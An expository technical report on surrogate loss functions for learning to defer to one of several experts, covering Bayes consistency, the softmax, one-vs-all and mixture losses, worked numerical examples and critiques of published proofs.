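# Surrogate losses for learning to defer to one of several experts, and their consistency guarantees

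## The decision to be learned, and what a surrogate loss must guarantee

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that studies systems that either answer an input with their own classifier or pass it to an expert. The expert may be a person or another model, usually a larger and more expensive one. In content moderation, for example, software often handles the obvious posts and human moderators review the rest. Building such a system requires learning both a classifier and a deferral rule, which determines whether the classifier or an expert answers each input.

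Learning to defer grew out of work on classifiers with a reject option, which Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces to C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970. In the simplest version, the classifier abstains when its confidence is too low, and every abstention carries the same penalty. A fixed penalty does not reflect how good the expert is on the case at hand. In 2018, David Madras and colleagues made the penalty depend on the expert's own decisions. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, then gave the first training loss for more than two classes with a proof that minimising it leads to the best possible decisions. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, extended the theory to several experts.

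Since then, much of the debate has been about which loss function to use in training. The error rate of the whole system is easy to write down, but gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, cannot use it. Researchers therefore minimise a substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate that works with one expert may work much less well with ten.

### The data and the deferral loss

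Let x be an input, such as a photograph of a skin lesion, and let Y be its true label, one of K classes. There are J experts, and M_j is the label that expert j gives. A training example consists of x, the label y and the predictions m_1, …, m_J, so every expert's prediction must be collected for every training case. The classifier h maps x to a class. The deferral rule r maps x to an integer from 0 to J. The classifier answers if r(x) = 0, and expert j answers if r(x) = j.

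The deferral loss on one case is the mistake of whoever answers. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, write it as

L_def = 1{r(x) = 0} · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + Σ_j 1{r(x) = j} · 1{m_j ≠ y},

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Its average over all cases is the error rate of the whole system. "System loss", "target system loss" and "0-1 learning-to-defer loss" are other names for the same quantity.

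Consulting an expert also takes time and money. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, therefore replace the expert's plain error 1{m_j ≠ y} with a general cost c_j(x, y), assuming only that it has lower and upper bounds in [0, 1]. One natural choice is a_j · 1{m_j ≠ y} + b_j, where a_j weights the expert's errors and b_j is a fee for consulting the expert. Setting a_j = 1 and b_j = 0 gives plain error, and using a single expert with a constant cost gives the old reject option.

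### The best possible decision

Two families of probabilities determine what an ideal system would do. The class probability η_k(x) is the probability that the true label is k, given the input x. The expert accuracy α_j(x) is the probability that expert j is right, given x:

η_k(x) = P(Y = k | X = x),  α_j(x) = P(M_j = Y | X = x).

Suppose for now that h and r may be any functions at all. Then the choice at one input places no restriction on the choice at another, and minimising the average deferral loss comes down to minimising the expected loss separately at each x. There are K + J options. Answering with class k is wrong with probability 1 − η_k(x), and asking expert j leads to a mistake with probability 1 − α_j(x). The best option is the one with the smallest of these numbers, which is to say the one with the largest η_k(x) or α_j(x). This is the Bayes rule for deferral (the name has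 nothing to do with Bayes' theorem as such):

- if max_k η_k(x) ≥ max_j α_j(x), answer with the most probable class;
- otherwise, ask the expert with the largest α_j(x).

Montreuil and colleagues assign ties to the classifier, while Mozannar and Sontag assign them to the expert. The expected loss is the same either way.

We will compare losses on an example input x with three classes, whose probabilities are η = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and two experts, whose accuracies are α = (0.7, 0.5). The classifier's best answer is class 1, with an expected loss of 0.4. Expert 1 has an expected loss of 0.3 and expert 2 has 0.5, so the best action is to defer to expert 1.

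With general costs, the comparison is between 1 − max_k η_k(x) and the smallest expected cost E(c_j | x). If consulting expert 1 adds a fee b to its error, deferring to it has an expected cost of 0.3 + b, and the classifier is the better choice whenever b exceeds 0.1. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) expresses the single-expert rule as a margin, with the ideal system deferring only when the expert's accuracy exceeds the classifier's by at least the extra cost.

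An expert can have an accuracy of 0.7 when the best possible classifier has only 0.6, but only if the expert has information about the label that x does not contain. If M_j depended on x alone, apart from random noise unrelated to the label, then α_j(x) would equal Σ_k η_k(x) · P(M_j = k | x), which is a weighted average of the class probabilities and so cannot exceed the largest of them. A dermatologist who has met the patient, for example, can be more accurate than any classifier that sees only a photograph. The usual reason for deferring to a larger model that sees the same photograph is that it can easily beat the trained classifier, even though it cannot beat the best possible one.

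The two families also differ in form, which causes much of the later difficulty. The class probabilities sum to one because a case has exactly one true label, but the total expert accuracy Σ_j α_j(x) can lie anywhere between 0 and J because several experts, or none, can be right about the same case. In the example it is 1.2, so all five numbers sum to 2.2 and are not a probability distribution over five options. Montreuil and colleagues describe the target of learning as a pair consisting of a point η(x) on the probability simplex (the set of non-negative vectors that sum to one) and a separate vector α(x) of J numbers between 0 and 1.

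The Bayes rule does not depend on how often the experts are right together, because the system asks only one of them. If experts 1 and 2 have accuracies of 0.7 and 0.5, both could be right on anywhere from 20% to 50% of such cases, but expert 1 is the one to ask whatever the overlap. Training losses can still be sensitive to this overlap.

Liu and colleagues also infer that adding an expert to the pool cannot make the ideal system worse, because it cannot lower max_j α_j(x). If a real system does get worse, the cause is in how it was trained, whether the surrogate, the optimisation, the model or the amount of data.

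### Why training needs a surrogate

In practice, η and α are unknown, so a model has to learn the decision from examples. The model usually computes one score for each option, g_1(x), …, g_K(x) for the classes and d_1(x), …, d_J(x) for the experts, and the system takes the option with the highest score. Suppose the scores at the example input are 2.0, 1.0 and 0 for the classes and 1.9 and 1.5 for the experts. The system then answers with class 1 and has an expected loss of 0.4. Raising expert 1's score by 0.05 changes nothing, but raising it by 0.11 makes the system defer to expert 1, and the expected loss drops abruptly to 0.3.

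Gradient descent improves a model by measuring how the loss responds to a tiny change in each parameter. Here that response is zero almost everywhere, and at the few points where the decision flips, the loss jumps and has no derivative. Other search methods do not solve the problem in general. Even for ordinary two-class problems, minimising the number of training errors is computationally intractable for many classes of functions, as *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) notes.

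A surrogate loss is a smoother function of the scores that one minimises in place of the deferral loss. Most surrogates are convex in the scores, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. If the model is linear in its parameters, the training problem is then convex too, and standard methods solve it. Training a deep network is not a convex problem, but every example still provides a useful gradient.

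### Bayes consistency

Training minimizes the surrogate loss in place of the deferral loss, so doing well on the surrogate should mean doing well on the deferral loss. The surrogate risk is the expected surrogate loss. A surrogate is Bayes-consistent if driving its risk to the minimum over all functions also drives the expected deferral loss to its minimum. Verma and colleagues require that, for every distribution of the data and every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that a surrogate risk within δ of its minimum guarantees an expected deferral loss within ε of its minimum.

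One can check the property one input at a time. Bartlett and colleagues gave the test for two classes, labelled +1 and −1, where the sign of a single score f determines the decision. For a fixed probability p of label +1, the test compares the lowest expected surrogate loss over all scores with the lowest over scores of the wrong sign. The surrogate passes if the second is strictly larger whenever p differs from 1/2. For the exponential loss, exp(−yf), with p = 0.7, the overall minimum is 2√(0.7 · 0.3) ≈ 0.917, while the minimum over scores of the wrong sign is 1, at f = 0. The two minima are equal only at p = 1/2, where the decision does not matter.

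Bartlett and colleagues named this property "classification calibration". Tewari and Bartlett (2007), in *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods*, proved that the corresponding pointwise condition for more than two classes is equivalent to Bayes consistency. They also found that many natural-looking extensions of sound two-class losses fail this condition, so a proof for a simple case does not automatically extend to a larger one.

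In 2022 Patrick Hemmer and colleagues proposed a mixture-of-experts loss for deferral. It blends the classifier's probabilities with the experts' votes, using weights that sum to one, and maximises the blended probability of the true label. Whichever of them has the largest weight then answers. Verma and colleagues classify this loss as inconsistent, and a small example shows why. With ten equally likely classes and one expert who is right 45% of the time whatever the label, the loss is minimised when the expert has weight 0.39 and the classifier 0.61. The classifier therefore answers, and it is wrong 90% of the time, whereas the expert would have been wrong 55% of the time. This happens because the classifier's weight covers all ten classes together, while the Bayes rule compares the expert's accuracy with the probability of the single most likely class.

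Consistency is a property in the limit, and its practical value is easy to overestimate. It concerns the minimum over all functions, whereas a real network can represent only some of them (guarantees for limited model classes are a separate topic). It doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will get near the minimum, or indicate how much data that would take. Even close to the minimum, the guarantee can be loose. For the two-class exponential loss, the bound of Bartlett and colleagues implies that when the surrogate risk is within 0.02 of its minimum, the error rate may still be about 0.20 above the best possible, and they proved that no tighter bound of this type holds for all distributions. A consistency proof is best treated as a basic requirement, because an inconsistent loss can lead to the wrong decision even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser.

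### The other meaning of "calibrated"

Many papers call a consistent surrogate "calibrated", after the term "classification calibration". The same papers often also use "calibrated" to describe predicted probabilities that match observed frequencies. Verma and colleagues use both senses within a few pages. This report uses the word only in the second sense.

Many deferral systems yield an estimate t_j(x) of the expert accuracy α_j(x). The estimate has confidence calibration if, among all the cases where it equals c, expert j is right in a fraction c of them:

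P(M_j = Y | t_j(X) = c) = c for every c between 0 and 1.

When the system puts an expert's chance at 0.7, the expert should be right 70% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the stated confidence and the observed frequency,

ECE = E | P(M_j = Y | t_j(X) = c) − c |,

with the average running over the values c = t_j(x) that occur. In practice one sorts the test cases into bins of similar confidence and compares the two numbers in each bin.

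Consistency is a property of a loss function, while confidence calibration is a property of a trained model's outputs. Each can occur without the other. A consistent loss only has to give the right option the highest score in the limit, so a trained model may rank the options correctly even if its probabilities are badly wrong. Conversely, if an expert is right on 90% of one half of the inputs and 50% of the other half, an estimate of 0.7 for every input has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. But that estimate is useless for deciding when to ask the expert, because it does not distinguish between the two halves. A low ECE is worth having, particularly if people will see the probabilities, but it does not show that the deferral decisions are good.

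### Two losses for a single expert

With one expert the model has K + 1 scores, g_1, …, g_K and d. Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as an extra class. They pass all the scores through one softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total, so that the outputs q_1, …, q_K and q_d are positive and sum to one. Their loss on one example is

L_softmax = −log q_y − 1{m = y} · log q_d.

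The first term is the cross-entropy loss of ordinary classification, which raises the output for the true class. The second term raises the deferral output, but only on examples where the expert is right.

To see why this is consistent, average the loss over the label and the expert's answer at a fixed x. The result is −Σ_k η_k log q_k − α log q_d, a cross-entropy whose weights sum to 1 + α. A cross-entropy reaches its minimum when the outputs are proportional to the weights, hence

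q_k = η_k / (1 + α),  q_d = α / (1 + α).

All the numbers shrink by the same factor, so their order does not change and the highest output belongs to the option that the Bayes rule picks. Inverting the last formula gives the expert accuracy, α = q_d / (1 − q_d).

Mozannar and Sontag also allow a tunable weight a on the first term for examples that the expert gets right. A value below 1 lets the classifier concentrate on the examples that the expert gets wrong, but Verma and Nalisnick (2022) point out in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that the loss is consistent only when a = 1. In the example input with only expert 2 available (α = 0.5), if the expert is equally reliable on every class and a = 0.5, the weight on class 1 falls from 0.6 to 0.6 · (0.5 + 0.5 · 0.5) = 0.45. Deferral keeps its weight of 0.5, so the system defers even though the classifier is the better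 choice.

Verma and Nalisnick object to the softmax loss mainly because the expert accuracy recovered from it can exceed 1. Since α is at most 1, q_d should never be above 1/2, but a softmax can output 0.8, and the formula then gives an accuracy of 4. With two equally likely classes and an expert who is always right, the ideal outputs are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so the slightest overshoot in q_d produces an impossible probability. Verma and Nalisnick tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the others. The estimated accuracy exceeded 1 on 39.4% of the test images. After they capped those values at 1, the ECE was 7.58%.

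Their alternative drops the shared softmax and treats each score as a separate yes-or-no question: is the label k, and is the expert right? With the logistic loss φ(t) = log(1 + exp(−t)), which is small when t is large and positive, the one-vs-all loss is

L_OvA = φ(g_y) + Σ_{k ≠ y} φ(−g_k) + 1{m = y} · φ(d) + 1{m ≠ y} · φ(−d).

Averaging at a fixed x splits this into K + 1 independent two-class problems. The one for class k is η_k φ(g_k) + (1 − η_k) φ(−g_k), and the one for the expert has the same shape with α in place of η_k. Each is at its minimum when the sigmoid of the score, 1 / (1 + exp(−score)), equals the probability in question. The sigmoid increases with the score, so the highest score again marks the Bayes choice, and the loss is consistent. For the example input with expert 1 alone, the two losses have these ideal outputs:

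| Option | Probability of being right | Softmax output | One-vs-all output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer class 1 | 0.6 | 0.353 | 0.6 |
| Answer class 2 | 0.3 | 0.176 | 0.3 |
| Answer class 3 | 0.1 | 0.059 | 0.1 |
| Ask expert 1 | 0.7 | 0.412 | 0.7 |

Both columns lead to deferral. The one-vs-all output for the expert is the estimate of α, and it lies between 0 and 1 however poor the training. In the CIFAR-10 test its ECE was 3.01%. That result covers only one simulated expert on one dataset, but the out-of-range values follow from the softmax formula and could occur with any expert or dataset. Away from the exact minimum, the K one-vs-all class outputs need not sum to one, so they may not form a proper distribution over the classes. Verma and Nalisnick use only the largest as a confidence. They also caution that one-vs-all training may work poorly when data are scarce or some classes are very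 rare.

### What a second expert adds

With a single expert, the deferral rule only decides whether to defer. When there are several, it must also choose which one to ask, and Verma and colleagues count this choice as equally important. In the example, a system that wrongly keeps the case has an expected loss of 0.4 instead of 0.3. One that rightly defers but picks expert 2 has an expected loss of 0.5, which is worse than not deferring.

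The training signal also changes with several experts, because any subset of them may be right on the same example, and the designer of a loss has to decide how much credit each one gets. The most direct extension of both losses gives every expert its own score and term. In the softmax version, all those terms share one denominator, which in the example grows from 1.7 with expert 1 alone to 2.2 with both experts.

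## The softmax loss for several experts

With J experts, one softmax turns all K + J scores into outputs q_1, …, q_{K+J}, where q_{K+j} belongs to expert j. Verma and colleagues define the loss on one example as

L_softmax = −log q_y − Σ_j 1{m_j = y} · log q_{K+j}.

The loss has one log term for the true class and one for each expert who was right. If no expert was right, only the ordinary cross-entropy remains. With J = 1, the formula is Mozannar and Sontag's loss.

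The formula uses an expert's prediction only to check whether it matches the label, so it doesn't matter which wrong label an expert gave. Mozannar and Sontag used this in a single-expert test where expert data were scarce. They had expert labels for 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and none for another 50,000. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict whether the expert would be right, used its predictions for the other 50,000, and then trained the system on all the images with the softmax loss. It reached 96.3% accuracy, against 95.1% for a baseline that models the classifier and the expert separately and compares their confidences. The same method should work for several experts, but it would need one such model per expert.

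### One training example

The scores used earlier to show why the deferral loss has no useful gradient were 2.0, 1.0 and 0 for the classes and 1.9 and 1.5 for the experts. Their softmax outputs are 0.332, 0.122, 0.045, 0.300 and 0.201. If the true label is class 1, and expert 1 answers class 1 while expert 2 answers class 3, the loss is −log 0.332 − log 0.300 ≈ 1.103 + 1.204 ≈ 2.31.

The derivative of the term −log q_t with respect to the score of option i is q_i − 1 if i = t and q_i otherwise. Montreuil and colleagues add up 1 + n of these terms, one for the true class and one for each of the n experts who were right. The derivative of the sum is (1 + n) · q_i − 1 for each of these options and (1 + n) · q_i for every other option. Gradient descent moves each score in the opposite direction. The last three columns below give that movement, before multiplying by the step size, for the same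 scores and true label.

| Option | Output | Neither expert right | Only expert 1 right | Both experts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 (true) | 0.332 | +0.668 | +0.337 | +0.005 |
| Class 2 | 0.122 | −0.122 | −0.244 | −0.366 |
| Class 3 | 0.045 | −0.045 | −0.090 | −0.135 |
| Expert 1 | 0.300 | −0.300 | +0.400 | +0.100 |
| Expert 2 | 0.201 | −0.201 | −0.402 | +0.396 |

When only expert 1 is right, class 1 and expert 1 both rise and everything else falls. The movements would stop once each right option held an equal share, 1/(1 + n), of the total output. With both experts right that share is one third. Class 1 is already there, so its score barely moves, although class 1 is the correct answer. This competition between classes and experts can make the classifier worse as the pool grows.

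It also means that the loss cannot reach zero on an example that at least one expert gets right, even for a system that never errs. If n experts are right, the lowest possible loss on the example is (1 + n) · log(1 + n), which is 0 for no experts, 1.39 for one and 3.30 for two. Training losses are therefore not comparable between systems with different expert pools, and a loss that levels off at 3 may not indicate a problem. Comparing systems requires the deferral loss on held-out cases.

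### Deriving the loss from the deferral loss

Verma and colleagues obtained their formula by analogy with the single-expert one and then proved it sound. Mao and colleagues start from the deferral loss instead, and their route explains where the extra terms come from. Treat the whole system as one classifier f over K + J labels, where f(x) = K + j means that expert j answers. With a cost c_j for asking expert j, the deferral loss is

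L_def = 1{f ≠ y} · 1{f ≤ K} + Σ_j c_j · 1{f = K + j}.

A deferral label is never the true label, so f ≠ y holds automatically whenever the system defers. The product in the first term therefore equals 1{f ≠ y} − Σ_j 1{f = K + j}, and

L_def = 1{f ≠ y} − Σ_j (1 − c_j) · 1{f = K + j}.

Now write 1{f = K + j} as 1 − 1{f ≠ K + j}:

L_def = 1{f ≠ y} + Σ_j (1 − c_j) · 1{f ≠ K + j} − Σ_j (1 − c_j).

The last sum does not depend on f, so it does not affect training. The other terms form a weighted sum of J + 1 ordinary classification errors. One has correct label y and weight 1. The others have correct label K + j and weight 1 − c_j, one for each expert j.

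In the training example above, expert 1 has weight 1 and expert 2 has weight 0. Answering class 1 gives 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, asking expert 1 gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and asking expert 2 gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. These values match the number of mistakes each choice leads to.

Up to here everything is an identity. The approximation enters when a smooth multiclass loss replaces each classification error. Writing ℓ(i) for the value of such a loss when i counts as the correct label, the result is

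L = ℓ(y) + Σ_j (1 − c_j) · ℓ(K + j).

With ℓ(i) = −log q_i and c_j = 1{m_j ≠ y}, this is the softmax loss. Mao credits Yuzhou Cao and colleagues with a similar 2022 construction for classifiers that abstain, which also starts from any consistent multiclass loss.

### Why the minimum gives the Bayes rule

Fix an input x and average the softmax loss over the label and the experts' answers. The indicator 1{m_j = y} averages to α_j, so the expected loss is

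−Σ_k η_k · log q_k − Σ_j α_j · log q_{K+j}.

This step doesn't need Verma and colleagues' assumption that the experts' predictions are independent. Each expert has a separate term in the loss, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not the predictions are independent. So for given accuracies, how often the experts agree affects how much the gradient varies from example to example, but not where the minimum is.

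Let A = Σ_j α_j be the total expert accuracy. Averaging the derivatives of the previous subsection but one gives (1 + A) · q_k − η_k for the score of class k and (1 + A) · q_{K+j} − α_j for the score of expert j. The expected loss is convex in the scores, so it is at its minimum where all these derivatives are zero:

q_k = η_k / (1 + A),  q_{K+j} = α_j / (1 + A).

(If an option has probability zero, its output only approaches zero as its score falls without limit.) As with one expert, every option has the same divisor, so the option with the highest output is the Bayes choice. Solving these equations for α_j is also possible, but each expert's estimate then depends on the outputs of all the others. The proof in Verma and colleagues' appendix misprints the divisor as 1 − A, which would be negative in the running example; their main text has 1 + A.

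In that example, the divisor is 2.2, so the ideal outputs are 0.273, 0.136 and 0.045 for the classes and 0.318 and 0.227 for the experts. The system asks expert 1 because its output is the largest.

Bayes consistency requires a model to decide correctly even when its loss is only close enough to the minimum, since training doesn't reach the minimum exactly. A model that wrongly answers class 1 here must have q_1 at least as large as expert 1's output. Under that restriction, the lowest expected loss is 3.233, reached when both outputs equal 0.295. The unrestricted minimum is 3.229, so a model within 0.003 of it at this input cannot answer class 1. The same calculation gives a positive gap for every option that is worse than the best one, which is the pointwise condition for consistency. The gap here is small, though, given that the wrong choice raises the error rate at this input by 0.1.

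The proof extends to the whole family. Dividing the weights η_k and α_j by 1 + A gives a probability distribution over K + J labels, and the expected deferral surrogate is 1 + A times the expected value of ℓ under that distribution. If ℓ is consistent for ordinary classification, minimising this expected value selects the most probable label, which is the option with the largest η_k or α_j. The deferral loss is therefore consistent whenever ℓ is, as Liu and colleagues also note.

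### Fees and other base losses

General costs change only the experts' weights in the expected loss, replacing α_j with 1 − E(c_j | x) for expert j. If expert 1 in the running example charges a fee of 0.15 on top of the cost of any error, its weight drops from 0.7 to 0.55. Class 1, with weight 0.6, then has the highest output, which is the correct result for any fee above 0.1.

The theory of Mao and colleagues requires costs between 0 and 1, but adding a fee can push a cost above 1. With a fee of 0.15, an error by expert 1 has a cost of 1.15. The weight 1 − c_1 is then −0.15, and the corresponding term of the softmax loss is 0.15 · log q_{K+1}. This term falls without limit as q_{K+1} approaches zero, so a network flexible enough to fit single examples could lower its training loss indefinitely without making any better decisions.

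Mozannar and Sontag's original version for general costs avoids negative weights by weighting each option by the highest cost of any option on that example minus the option's own cost. When expert 1 is wrong, the highest cost is 1.15, so the true class has weight 1.15, each wrong class 0.15 and expert 1 zero. Each weight is 0.15 higher than 1 − c, so the ranking by expected cost doesn't change. But wrong classes now have positive weight. In single-expert systems with fees, Liu and colleagues trace one kind of classifier underfitting, where the classifier ends up worse than the same network trained alone, to a similar term.

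The base loss ℓ is a freer choice. Mao and colleagues work through about ten, including squared, exponential and hinge-type losses. Three of them are functions of the same softmax outputs and are easy to compare with the logarithm:

- the sum-exponential loss, ℓ(i) = 1/q_i − 1;
- the generalised cross-entropy, ℓ(i) = (1 − q_i^a) / a, with a between 0 and 1;
- the mean absolute error, ℓ(i) = 1 − q_i.

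The generalised cross-entropy approaches the logarithm as a goes to 0 and becomes the mean absolute error at a = 1. Minimising the expected loss under each gives outputs proportional to the square root of the weight for the sum-exponential loss, to the weight itself for the logarithm, and to the weight raised to the power 1/(1 − a) for the generalised cross-entropy. In the running example, without fees, the ideal outputs are:

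| Option | Weight | Sum-exponential | Logarithm | Generalised cross-entropy, a = 0.7 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.6 | 0.243 | 0.273 | 0.301 | 0 |
| Class 2 | 0.3 | 0.172 | 0.136 | 0.030 | 0 |
| Class 3 | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.045 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Expert 1 | 0.7 | 0.263 | 0.318 | 0.504 | 1 |
| Expert 2 | 0.5 | 0.222 | 0.227 | 0.164 | 0 |

All four losses lead to expert 1, but they differ in how far they separate it from class 1 and in what else can be inferred from the outputs. Estimating the experts' accuracies requires inverting the formula for the loss used in training, which is impossible with the mean absolute error. The generalised cross-entropy and the mean absolute error are not convex in the scores, so training can stop short of the global minimum even with a linear model.

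Mao and colleagues used the generalised cross-entropy with a = 0.7 in their experiments. Its terms are bounded, so the loss cannot fall to minus infinity when weights are negative, as they can be under one of the two cost functions tested, error plus a fee. The classifier was a very small residual network and the experts were larger ones. With plain error as the cost, system accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 73.3% with one expert to 77.1% with two and 78.7% with three. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it rose from 92.1% to 93.2% and 93.5%. Each added expert was a larger network than those before it, so these figures do not separate the effect of having more experts from that of having better ones, and they cover only a small pool of experts.

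Another test shows more directly that the method can tell experts apart. One expert was always right on the first three CIFAR-10 classes and guessed on the rest, while another was always right on the next three. On images from the first three classes, the trained system sent 49.7% to the matching specialist, classified 46.8% itself and sent 3.6% to the wrong specialist. On the next three classes, it sent 63.1% to the matching specialist and 3.3% to the wrong one.

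### A mixture loss that picks the wrong option

Giving every class and every expert a separate output may look like an odd way to set up a choice among J + 1 decision makers. A more natural design has one network that predicts the label and another that distributes trust over the team. Hemmer, Schellhammer and colleagues (2022), in *Forming Effective Human-AI Teams*, built exactly this. With weights w_0 for the classifier and w_1, …, w_J for the experts, summing to one, and class probabilities p_1, …, p_K, label i has the blended probability

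P_team(i) = w_0 · p_i + Σ_j w_j · 1{m_j = i},

and the training loss is −log P_team(y). In use, the member with the largest weight answers alone.

In early tests on a set of tweets with 2 to 20 simulated experts, the method beat the best single expert by 7.9% on average and a classifier working alone by 6.8%. But the loss is inconsistent, as the earlier ten-class example showed.

Verma and colleagues offer a proof of this in their appendix. They take a single input with two labels, 0 and 1, where label 1 has probability p, and one expert who is always right. The ideal system always defers and never errs, and the mixture loss reaches its minimum of zero when the expert has all the weight. They then give the expert a weight of 0.5 − δ and the classifier a weight of 0.5 + δ, and have the classifier predict label 0 with certainty. The classifier has the larger weight, so the system uses its prediction,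 which is wrong with probability p. The expected mixture loss is −p · log(0.5 − δ). Verma and colleagues bound this by p · (0.5 + δ), using log t ≤ t − 1, and choose p = δ/(0.5 + δ). The loss then appears to lie within δ of its minimum while the system makes the wrong decision, for any δ, however small.

The argument fails as printed. The inequality log t ≤ t − 1 makes p · (0.5 + δ) a lower bound on the loss, but the proof requires an upper bound. For example, at δ = 0.1, −log 0.4 is 0.92, which is more than 0.6. Choosing a smaller p would repair that step, but there is a more serious gap. Consistency concerns one fixed distribution, and here p changes with δ, so the extra error p shrinks to zero as the loss approaches its minimum. If p is held fixed between 0 and 1, driving the loss to zero forces all the weight onto the expert, and the system defers as it should.

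The conclusion is still correct, and a less reliable expert is enough to prove it. Take two equally likely labels and one expert who is right 70% of the time on either. By symmetry, the classifier's best output is 0.5 for each label, whatever the weights. The true label then has a blended probability of 1 − w_0/2 when the expert is right and w_0/2 when the expert is wrong, so the expected loss is

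−0.7 · log(1 − w_0/2) − 0.3 · log(w_0/2).

This expected loss has its only minimum, 0.611, at w_0 = 0.6. Any weights that lead to deferral have w_0 ≤ 0.5 and an expected loss of at least 0.617. A system trained to the minimum therefore uses the classifier, whose error rate is 50%, instead of deferring to the expert, whose error rate is 30%. In the same case, the softmax loss is minimized by outputs of 0.294 for each label and 0.412 for the expert, so the system defers.

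The mixture system fails over a wide range of expert accuracies. With K equally likely labels and an expert of accuracy α on each, the minimum lies at w_0 = K(1 − α)/(K − 1) for any α above 1/K. The Bayes rule defers when α exceeds 1/K, but the mixture system defers only when α exceeds (K + 1)/(2K). With two labels, it does not defer to any expert whose accuracy is between 50% and 75%, and with ten labels, to any expert between 10% and 55%.

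The trained mixture is still a good predictor in these cases. In the two-label example, it gives the expert's answer a blended probability of 0.7, which is correct, and choosing the label with the highest blended probability would always follow the expert. The mistake comes from training a blend of everyone's answers and then using only one of them. Using the blend would require consulting every expert on every case, which defeats the purpose of deferral.

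Using several experts introduces another source of error. Suppose five experts always give the same answer and are right 90% of the time, again with two equally likely labels. The minimum determines only the experts' combined weight, 0.8, not how it is divided among them. If it is divided evenly, each expert gets 0.16, less than the classifier's 0.2, so the classifier answers and is wrong half the time. The softmax loss gives each expert an output proportional to 0.9 and each label an output proportional to 0.5, however many identical experts there are.

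An older mixture loss, which Mozannar and Sontag adapted from the work of Madras and colleagues, fails for a different reason. A system that minimizes it defers when the expert's error rate is below the entropy of the class probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, when the threshold should be the classifier's error rate. In the running example the entropy is 0.90, so with only expert 2 available the system defers to an expert with an error rate of 0.5, although the classifier's is 0.4.

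How much this matters in practice depends on the data. Verma and colleagues compared the softmax loss with the mixture loss of Hemmer and colleagues on three tasks, using 2 to 10 simulated experts. The two performed about equally well at detecting hate speech. On skin lesions and galaxy images, both fell below the accuracy of a single classifier with no experts. The softmax loss is consistent, so inconsistency cannot explain its poor results there.

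## The one-vs-all loss, and how far to trust the stated expert accuracies

Under the softmax loss, all K + J options share a total output of one, so a gain for one option is a loss for the others. The one-vs-all loss ends that competition by giving each option a two-class problem of its own. To extend the single-expert version, Verma and colleagues give every expert a score and a pair of terms:

L_OvA = φ(g_y) + Σ_{k ≠ y} φ(−g_k) + Σ_j [ 1{m_j = y} · φ(d_j) + 1{m_j ≠ y} · φ(−d_j) ].

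As before, φ(t) = log(1 + exp(−t)). K of the scores are used to predict whether the label is k, one for each class, and the other J are used to predict whether expert j is right, one for each expert. The system still takes the option with the highest score.

The earlier training example had scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0 for the classes and 1.9 and 1.5 for the experts. Each output is now the sigmoid of a single score. Gradient descent moves each score by the difference between the correct answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) and the output, again before multiplying by the step size:

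| Option | Output | Neither expert right | Only expert 1 right | Both experts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 (true) | 0.881 | +0.119 | +0.119 | +0.119 |
| Class 2 | 0.731 | −0.731 | −0.731 | −0.731 |
| Class 3 | 0.500 | −0.500 | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| Expert 1 | 0.870 | −0.870 | +0.130 | +0.130 |
| Expert 2 | 0.818 | −0.818 | −0.818 | +0.182 |

Under the one-vs-all loss, the classes receive the same correction no matter how many experts are right. Under the softmax loss, the movement of class 1 fell from +0.668 to +0.005 across the same three columns. The one-vs-all loss can also get arbitrarily close to zero on any single example, which the softmax loss cannot do if an expert is right.

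This independence holds for the scores, but they usually come from one network with shared hidden layers. With twenty experts, training the expert scores therefore still changes the weights that the classifier uses. Montreuil and colleagues later found that one-vs-all systems also lose accuracy as redundant experts are added, and these shared weights may be part of the reason.

### The consistency proof

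At a fixed x, the expected loss is

Σ_k [ η_k φ(g_k) + (1 − η_k) φ(−g_k) ] + Σ_j [ α_j φ(d_j) + (1 − α_j) φ(−d_j) ].

As with one expert, each bracket is a separate two-class problem, and it is smallest when the sigmoid of the score equals the corresponding probability. In the running example, with η = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and α = (0.7, 0.5), the ideal scores are 0.41, −0.85 and −2.20 for the classes and 0.85 and 0 for the experts, so the system defers to expert 1. If every probability is below one half, every ideal score is negative. A conventional one-vs-all classifier might then return "none of the above", but a deferral system can still choose the option with the highest score, because the sigmoid is increasing and that option therefore has the highest probability.

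Verma and colleagues state the theorem for any φ that is a strictly proper composite loss. *On the Calibration of Learning to Defer Systems* (Verma, 2022) explains the term. A loss on probabilities is strictly proper if its expected value is minimized only at the true probability. It is composite if a strictly increasing function, the link, turns that probability into a score. The logistic loss has the link log(p / (1 − p)), whose inverse is the sigmoid. The exponential loss exp(−t) is also a strictly proper composite loss, but its link is half as large, so recovering a probability from a score d requires 1 / (1 + exp(−2d)). Using the ordinary sigmoid instead would give 0.60 for the ideal score of an expert whose accuracy is 0.7.

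Consistency for two classes would not be enough. Minimizing the hinge loss max(0, 1 − t) identifies the more likely of two answers, but the ideal score is +1 for every probability above one half. In the running example, class 1 and expert 1 would both score +1, so the scores would not show that the expert is the better choice.

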